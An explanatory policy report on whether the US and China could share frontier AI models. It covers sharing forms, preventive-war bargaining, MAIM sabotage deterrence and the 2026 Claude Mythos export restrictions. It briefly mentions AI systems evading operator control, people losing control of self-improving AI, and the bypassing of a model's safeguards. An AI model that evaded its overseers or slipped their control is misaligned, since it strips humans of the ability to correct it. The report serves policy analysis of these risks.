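# Sharing Frontier AI Between Rival States: Whether Access Can Be Equal and What Governments Would Demand

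## What does sharing a frontier AI model involve?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build the strongest ones, and both governments regard the technology as critical to their rivalry. States share such a model through a standing agreement that lets one use the other's AI. The agreement may cover as little as a set of test results or as much as a jointly owned laboratory. These arrangements differ in what the recipient can do and in how much the supplier can still see, limit or withdraw.

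### Training a model and running it

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by a very large number of connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, describes how developers set these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses with further examples and feedback. It needs less computing power but a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

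Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing power it requires is called inference compute. Inference compute matters more than it once did because newer models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have the computing power for more steps. Two users with identical weights therefore get unequal service if one has more chips, because that user can ask more questions and have the model work longer on each.

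Once training ends, a model's weights are a computer file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy institute that works on US-European relations. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A copy costs almost nothing, works as well as the original and takes nothing away from the model's developer. Chips are harder to share because each one must be made in a factory that very few companies can build, and a chip that is busy with one user's work is not available for another's. Rostoum thinks computing power will very likely decide the contest between the United States and China, because Huawei, the Chinese telecom and chip company, can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can.

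The owner of a model can let others use it in two ways. Under hosted access, the owner keeps the weights. Users send requests over a network to computers the owner controls, which run the model and return the answers. The owner can record the requests, put filters around the model, limit its use and close accounts. The owner can instead hand over the weights, and the recipient then needs only enough chips to run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

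### The forms that sharing can take

The forms of sharing below run roughly from least to most. The order is not strict, because a state with good engineers and few chips might gain more from chips than from another state's model weights.

| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information | Test its own models for dangers and improve their safeguards | Choose what to disclose next |
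| Hosted access, limited version | Use the model for most work, but not in fields that the safeguards block | See requests, ration use, end access |
| Hosted access, full version | Use all of the model's abilities | See requests, ration use, end access |
| Weights | Run the model in private, modify it, remove its safeguards, pass it on | Withhold later versions |
| Training methods | Build and improve models of its own | Withhold later discoveries |
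| Chips | Train and run any model | Stop further deliveries |
| A jointly owned laboratory | Take part in building the model and in decisions about it | See most of the work; leave, at the price of losing its share |

Safety information is the form closest to current diplomacy. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that the two sides use it to exchange warnings about emerging threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control. But learning how to test for an ability can come close to learning how to build it. Sheehan would therefore weigh how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to a model's capabilities. If it made a model 25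 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Where the technical details look too risky to share, officials can keep to general approaches. The percentages are only illustrative, and he offers no way of measuring them, so each government would have to rely on its own experts to judge whether a technique's safety benefit outweighs the capability it adds.

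Anthropic, an American developer, already sells hosted access to one model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). Security and biomedical organisations can apply through verification programmes. A supplier can therefore widen or narrow what a particular customer gets without training a new model, so a state that received "the same model" as its supplier could still have a noticeably weaker product.

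The supplier's government can also end hosted access altogether. In June 2026 Washington made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' use of earlier versions of both models. It did so through an export control, a law or order that restricts supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Washington lifted the restriction on 30 June. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology as well as physical goods.

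A supplier that hosts a model can see the requests it receives but may not know who sent them. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American companies officially bar users in China, yet Chinese researchers and company experts reach American models through proxies abroad. The recipient may worry that the supplier sees too much. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they say allow American surveillance. The recipient can also use hosted access to train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and keep that model after access ends.

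A recipient that holds a model's weights avoids both the supplier's surveillance and the risk of being cut off. When Moonshot announced that it would publish Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that companies and governments would be able to customise it and run it on their own systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and use takes place outside any monitored environment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A government that transferred weights privately to another could require a contract against copying, but it would have little means of enforcing it.

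Even after transferring a model's weights, a supplier keeps some hold over the recipient, because models become outdated quickly and the supplier can withhold the next version. Moonshot itself releases in stages. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The recipient also cannot be sure what it has received. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and a Chinese official could reasonably say the same of an American model.

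Having a model's weights also does not show the recipient how to make a better model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open-weight releases, and none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Fuller sharing is possible, as when a public consortium in Switzerland released a national model with its data and training code. The leading companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. A supplier that shared them would give up the most durable part of its lead, and a recipient that also had the engineers and the chips would no longer need the supplier.

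A supplier of chips can count what it ships and stop shipping, but it cannot easily tell what a chip in someone else's data centre is doing. Renting out chips in the supplier's own data centres is much closer to hosted access, since the supplier can switch them off. A joint laboratory would combine everything above it in the table. Each partner's control would depend on where the computers were and whose staff ran them, and a partner that left would keep whatever its people had learned. The United States and China are a long way from such a laboratory. Sheehan doubts that even binding safety agreements between them are possible at present.

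### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies make the most capable AI models, though which company leads depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on that index of any publicly available model, 368. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of tests, which covers 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law.

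The best open-weight model is Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, a level that the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Other estimates of the lag are longer:

- Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, measured an average of four months for open-weight models since January 2026.
- On cybersecurity tasks the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
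- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in spring 2026.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions sometimes end up in training data and inflate the scores, so the private results are probably the better guide to ability. Security officials will care most about the cybersecurity figure. The lag is less than a year on all of these measures.

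These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. The leading laboratories hold stronger models than they release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about the systems companies use internally. Chinese companies may not keep releasing the weights of their best models. MacCarthy wrote in July that Beijing was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, although Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

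### Allies and rivals

When allies share a model, the supplier worries mainly that its secrets will leak or that it is helping a commercial competitor. Allies already cooperate fairly routinely on safety information. For example, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Neither government had much reason to fear what the other would do with that finding.

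A rival may use the shared model against the country that supplied it. A model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers, who do not need the very best model. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. MacCarthy writes that American officials suspected entities in China could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure, and that China's leaders have parallel fears about the United States.

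A supplier would want to keep a rival on hosted access, with the cybersecurity safeguards in place and a record of every request. The rival would then be sending its plans and problems through its adversary's computers and relying on a service that the adversary could end in a crisis. Allies run some of the same risk, since the June order covered every foreign national, including those from allied countries. MacCarthy expects that it will now be harder to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee, however, describes the distribution of Chinese model weights as a deliberate policy to make the world dependent on China.

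Safety information is the partial exception, because a supplier can gain from making a rival's models safer even while it tries to stay ahead of them. If a rival's model escapes its operators' control or helps someone make a pathogen, the damage may not stop at the rival's border.

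## Why does a rival's lead in AI threaten other states?

A rival with a better AI model may be able to attack the computer networks of a state that is behind. If the rival's lead keeps growing, it may later dictate terms on matters that have little to do with AI, such as territory or trade. A state that expects this has to decide what to do while it can still resist. Political scientists studied this predicament long before anyone applied it to AI, because they wanted to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

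### The commitment problem

War is costly, so two states that can foresee its likely result should both prefer a settlement that reflects that result. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions and gave two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. First, states hide their strength and resolve and bluff about both, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. Second, states may see a good settlement but not agree to it, because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists call the second a commitment problem.

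Suppose a state expects to be much stronger next year. To avoid an attack now, it would like to promise its rival a fair share permanently. But no court or police force can enforce that promise, and next year the stronger state will be able to offer less. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight while its odds are better, even if the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown.

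One of Fearon's examples is Germany in 1914. German leaders watched Russia's military power grow and were willing to run a serious risk of war, partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but there was little point because nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think fear of decline caused the war by itself. It made German leaders readier to gamble, and they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia.

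Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large a shift in power must be to make war unavoidable. The rising state can offer everything in dispute today, but for later years it can credibly offer only what would remain after it takes as much as it could win by force. If the total is less than the declining state could secure by fighting now, no offer will prevent war. If war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute and both states are patient, fighting is certain under Powell's formula once the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than 25 percentage points before the two sides can bargain again. When the same change comes in small steps, the states can adjust the terms as they go.

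Any promise about the future use of AI is hard to make binding. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses how the United States might reassure China. It could build its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a new AI without the same restriction. Delaney thinks the US government may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. He finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States after it had gained overwhelming power.

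### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real pair of states. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, the year after at 0.9 of that, and so on, which makes the whole stream worth 10. Each side loses 2 in a war, whoever wins, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The leader is growing stronger and makes the offers, but the most it can give up this year is this year's whole prize. The laggard's chance of winning a war is p1 if it fights now and p2 if it fights next year.

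Fighting now is worth 10 × p1 − 2 to the laggard. If it waits, the leader will offer it only as much as it could then get by fighting, which is 10 × p2 − 2, or nothing if that figure is negative. Peace therefore requires:

1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10 × p2 − 2) ≥ 10 × p1 − 2

If the two sides are evenly matched today, p1 is 0.5 and fighting now is worth 3 to the laggard. If the laggard's chance of winning then drops to 0.1, it would expect to lose more than it gained from a later war, so the leader can safely offer it nothing from next year on. Even if the leader hands over the entire prize this year, peace is worth only 1 to the laggard, which is less than 3, so it fights.

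A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side, while each can expect only 3 from war. But after the first year, the leader would have no reason to keep the split equal.

Sharing AI could change the outcome if it kept the laggard from falling so far behind:

| Laggard's chance of winning later (p2) | Value to it of fighting later | Most that peace can be worth to it | Value to it of fighting now |
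|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1 (it would not fight) | 1.00 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.90 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 2.80 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3 |

The laggard becomes willing to wait when p2 is about 0.42 or higher. If sharing keeps p2 at 0.45, peace is worth up to 3.25 to the laggard, which is more than war. The leader also does better. It has to give up only three quarters of the first year's prize, and its own share over time is worth 7, compared with the 3 it could expect from war. Fearon argued in 1995 that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may avoid an attack. He reads the European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, in this way.

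The sharing has to last, however. If the leader can switch off a hosted model next year, the laggard should still assume that p2 will be 0.1, and it is no more willing to wait than before. Handing over the weights is harder to reverse, but it may give the laggard the means to demand more. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union asked it for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for further concessions, and the Winter War followed.

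According to Powell, Fearon later found that two states can bargain over the sources of their own power without fighting, provided each concession changes the balance of power only a little. A single transfer that changes it a lot risks war. This favours sharing AI in stages, so long as no stage gives the recipient a sudden new military ability.

The example assumes that both governments know the odds, but companies keep their strongest models to themselves. It also assumes that a war settles the matter for good, but an attack on a rival's data centres might only delay its work. Its most serious omission is nuclear weapons. If the harm of war to the laggard were above 4 instead of 2, the laggard would accept even a fall to 0.1 rather than fight. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely exceed that level of harm. Nuclear weapons would also protect the laggard later, since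 a leader that pressed it too hard would be risking its own cities. An early attack then makes sense only to a government that thinks it can damage its rival's AI without starting a nuclear war, or that fears its own arsenal will be made useless by the rival's AI.

### How a small lead could become a decisive one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as an advantage, in technology and other things, large enough to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that AI would provide one, but their paper *Against racing to AGI* explains why some people expect it to. The expectation centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. On this view, a state with many such systems could automate most work and speed up all research, and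 its economic and technical superiority would then lead to military superiority.

A small lead might grow because AI can help build better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call AI research that runs without human researchers "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible way for one state to get far ahead of the others. A country with sole access to superhuman scientists might develop better missile defences, new kinds of drones and far more destructive cyberweapons, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They think its speed in producing new weapons would matter more than any particular weapon. They also warn that people could lose control of AI systems that design their own successors, which would give the leader's allies reason for alarm too.

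On this account, the threat depends on how far apart the two sides are. Delaney points out that the United States would not automatically become supreme by reaching any threshold a week before China. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good, China would probably keep its position. But he adds that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. With fewer chips it could run fewer automated researchers, so a shared model would not by itself close the gap.

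### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

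Their reasoning, with the support that Hendrycks and Khoja later added, goes through these steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the rest, and the rest could not rely on its assurances that it would not.
2. Powerful states will therefore treat a rival's attempt to get there alone as a threat to their survival.
3. They have the means to stop it. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.
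4. They will threaten sabotage and, if the threat fails, carry it out, beginning with limited measures and moving to more severe ones.
5. A state that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it holds back or negotiates.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible measures against a rival's AI development, including cyberattacks, tampering with models and, at the extreme, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It also gives three precedents: the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases are weak evidence about what would happen between two great powers, because Nazi Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and North Korea was far weaker than the United States.

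Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten one another's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and they want governments to make the threats more orderly. Under their proposal, governments would discuss which activities they could not tolerate and agree on a ladder of responses, starting with the mildest. They would also let each other check what they were doing and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout.

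Much of the criticism concerns when sabotage should begin. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack is for nuclear deterrence. A leader could add computing power gradually and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. The same problem arose with an earlier proposal cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier development, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. His proposal assumed that outsiders could detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time.

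Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering its own successors would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence doesn't need exact lines anyway. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying what would count, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The analogy works for extreme acts, which everyone would recognise. It works less well for the automation of research, because companies hand over tasks one at a time and nobody can say exactly when human researchers stopped mattering. The critic David Abecassis also argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier lines if necessary.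 An earlier line would leave more time, but a government would find it harder to justify attacking research that was still some way from being dangerous.

The leader might also protect its project from sabotage by moving it to fortified underground sites or spreading the training over many locations. Delaney sees this as a reason to doubt that sabotage would work, though he notes that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places and easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such protection would take time and money away from research, and that a state which went ahead with it while refusing all inspection would reveal its intentions. They accept that poor information about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks, but they blame this on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal. That may be fair, but a state still cannot credibly threaten a project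 it cannot find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires each side to have enough visibility as well as enough capacity for sabotage.

The gravest risk is that sabotage would lead to war. Data centres also serve the ordinary economy and the armed forces, so an attack on an AI project may look more hostile than the attacker intended. Delaney says that cyberattacks between rivals are routine, but that a missile strike on an adversary's civilian AI project would be far outside present norms. Those norms may be weakening. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, though these were not on American soil and Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think escalating gradually would reduce the danger, because early, limited sabotage would show how serious a state was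 and leave time to negotiate.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter at all. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful because it would push the rival towards less alarming methods and force it to spend resources on defence. They also doubt that any government would press on regardless once it understood what was coming. Their case that sabotage would slow a bid for dominance is stronger than their case that it would prevent one.

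Delaney has tried to quantify the dispute, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement. He treats the steps as largely independent, although he acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response.

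### Why a lead might not be decisive

Fearon, whose model explains why a declining state might strike early, doubts that AI will put a nuclear power in that position. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. According to the editors' summary of his chapter, AGI will not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike, or a perfect defence against them. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could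 not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Delaney reaches a similar view by considering an attack that only partly succeeds. For example, an attacker might use swarms of tiny drones to block missile launchers. If the attack missed some launchers, dozens of warheads could remain, and the victim would probably launch them.

This argument answers the fear of conquest well, but it is a less complete answer to Fearon's own 1995 argument, in which the declining state fears a worse peace rather than an invasion. A state that led in AI but could not disarm China might still outbid it for allies, undersell its industries and press it harder over Taiwan, and China would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over each loss. But these losses are also smaller than conquest, so a government has much less reason to risk a nuclear exchange to prevent them. If Fearon is right about the arsenals, a state that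 fell behind in AI would face years of unfavourable bargains but have only a limited motive for preventive war.

Having the best model is also different from getting the most out of it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND in July, treats building the most advanced system as only one part of the competition, separate from adopting AI across the economy and using it for military power. Over the long run, he argues, countries compete on the benefits they accumulate, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that trails in developing models could pull ahead later by managing that harm better. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

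Slow adoption gives a lagging state time to catch up, and theft can help it do so. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their work. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by computing power. Publicly available models are consistent with this so far, since the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by less than a year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers, and without such dominance the losers may recover in time. An intelligence recursion could still run faster than a rival can copy, but the leader would gain a decisive advantage only if its research accelerated sharply, it kept its secrets, and its armed forces and industry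 put the results to use before anyone responded.

### When fear of a lead creates the danger

A state that is behind in AI acts on what it believes about the leader's AI, and that belief may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a government that feared its rival was close to being able to launch one might attack to prevent it. Leaders who talk up a coming victory in AI may therefore increase the risk to their own country. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a danger in itself. They want the United States to put resilience first, so that it could withstand an adversary's AI-enabled attack however the technology develops. They do not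 present this as a way to win or slow the AI race.

Secrecy makes misjudgement more likely, but in the 2025 volume Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about the remedy. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She would prefer fast development that others can follow through published tests and visible computing use. Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument relies on rivals staying open while they race, and she admits that a state that expects a temporary lead may prefer to hide it.

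The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument, made by supporters of racing, that a state should race to develop AI whatever its rival does. The argument gives each state a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing then looks like the best choice for each state, even though both would be better off if both held back. The argument is flawed, they say, because it understates the risks of racing, which include preventive war and loss of control over AI, and overstates what the winner would get. It also treats the rival's choice as fixed, although racing makes a rival more likely to race and offering cooperation may make it less likely to.

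Several critics of sabotage look for ways to reduce the lagging state's fear. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protect the project so that an attack would fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or make peace more attractive to it. His examples of the third include agreements to share technology, and sharing plays that role in the worked example. Protection can make reassurance harder. If the United States fortifies its data centres and tightens security, Chinese sabotage becomes less likely to succeed, but Beijing also learns less about the work inside and has more reason to suspect a breakout. Delaney notes that supporters of mutual deterrence might therefore want American laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity,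 which would also make their models easier to steal.

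## What did governments do when access to Claude Mythos was restricted?

Between April and August 2026, most governments could not use Claude Mythos, an American AI model that Anthropic considered too good at breaking into software to sell openly. US officials sought it for their own agencies, then barred all foreign nationals from the newest version and lifted the ban 18 days later. Allied governments had little say in these decisions. Anthropic does not serve China, and Chinese officials worried that the United States would use the model against them.

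### The limited release in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but held it back from general sale. The company's reason was that the model was so strong at cybersecurity research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It had already found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

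Anthropic tried to give software makers a head start over attackers through Project Glasswing. Its first members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which could test Claude Mythos against their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offered the model from data centres in Virginia to a list of approved organisations. AWS gave priority to companies that the internet depends on and maintainers of open-source software, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

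Foreign governments without access still benefited from this, because their computers run much of the same software and receive the same security patches. But they could not use Mythos to check software written in their own countries or to find weaknesses in how their own networks were set up. A government that expected a rival to use the model against it would want to do both.

In February President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) traces the quarrel to the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also kept defence contractors from using its models in government work. Yet by 16 April the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos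 Preview inside the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

Some foreign institutions also got access. The Information (2026) reported that by mid-May Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a newer version and found that it could carry out cyberattacks that the earlier one could not. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to the announcements listed in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* notes that Canada got access in early June. Up to this point, Anthropic, a private company, decided which foreign states could use the model.

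### A request in Singapore

At a conference in Singapore in April, an employee of a Chinese think tank also asked Anthropic's representatives for access to Mythos, The New York Times reported in May. Anthropic declined, according to *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*, Keegan's summary of the article. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the meeting behind closed doors, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. It was a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial meeting that often prepares for formal talks between governments.

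The exchange alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The newspaper reported the request and the refusal as fact, but the officials inferred Beijing's approval. Their inference is plausible, because Chinese participants in such dialogues often have ties to the state and would expect their words to reach Washington. However, Track 2 meetings exist partly so that people can try out ideas without committing anyone. Even if Beijing approved the request, it may have wanted the model, or only wanted to learn how Anthropic would answer.

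Anthropic prohibits all use of its products from within China (Fortune, 2026), so its refusal followed its general policy. In April the decision was also largely the company's own, because Mythos ran on computers in the United States and American export rules did not clearly cover foreigners who only sent it requests over a network. That gap in the rules may help explain the alarm in the White House.

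### The order of 12 June

At the start of June, Washington's policy on such models was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It explicitly avoided a licensing system. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 with fewer. Over the next three weeks, customers' access to them changed as follows:

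| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Two anonymous sources, each with an interest in the dispute, gave conflicting accounts of whether the government had objected before the release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Axios' *Scoop* cites an administration official who said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the models.

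The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It required a licence to export either model to any country or to transfer it to any foreign national inside the United States. American law treats such a domestic transfer as a "deemed export" to the person's home country. The order therefore covered a British engineer in San Francisco as well as a ministry in London, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach.

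He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied. Companies generally do not export their models but let customers use them remotely, which the export regulations do not control. Loveless's point that these controls have always covered software does not fully settle whether the power applied, because a customer of a hosted model never receives the software. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

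Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, whose researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with senior officials, including the Treasury secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Sherwood News. Officials also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had already used the same method to bypass the safeguards, though Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

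The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until US national security agencies had strengthened their defences, which might take a few weeks. Allied governments needed to strengthen theirs too, and the order took away a tool for doing so. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Washington had also expressed concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a telecom firm in South Korea, a US ally.

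### Anthropic's objections

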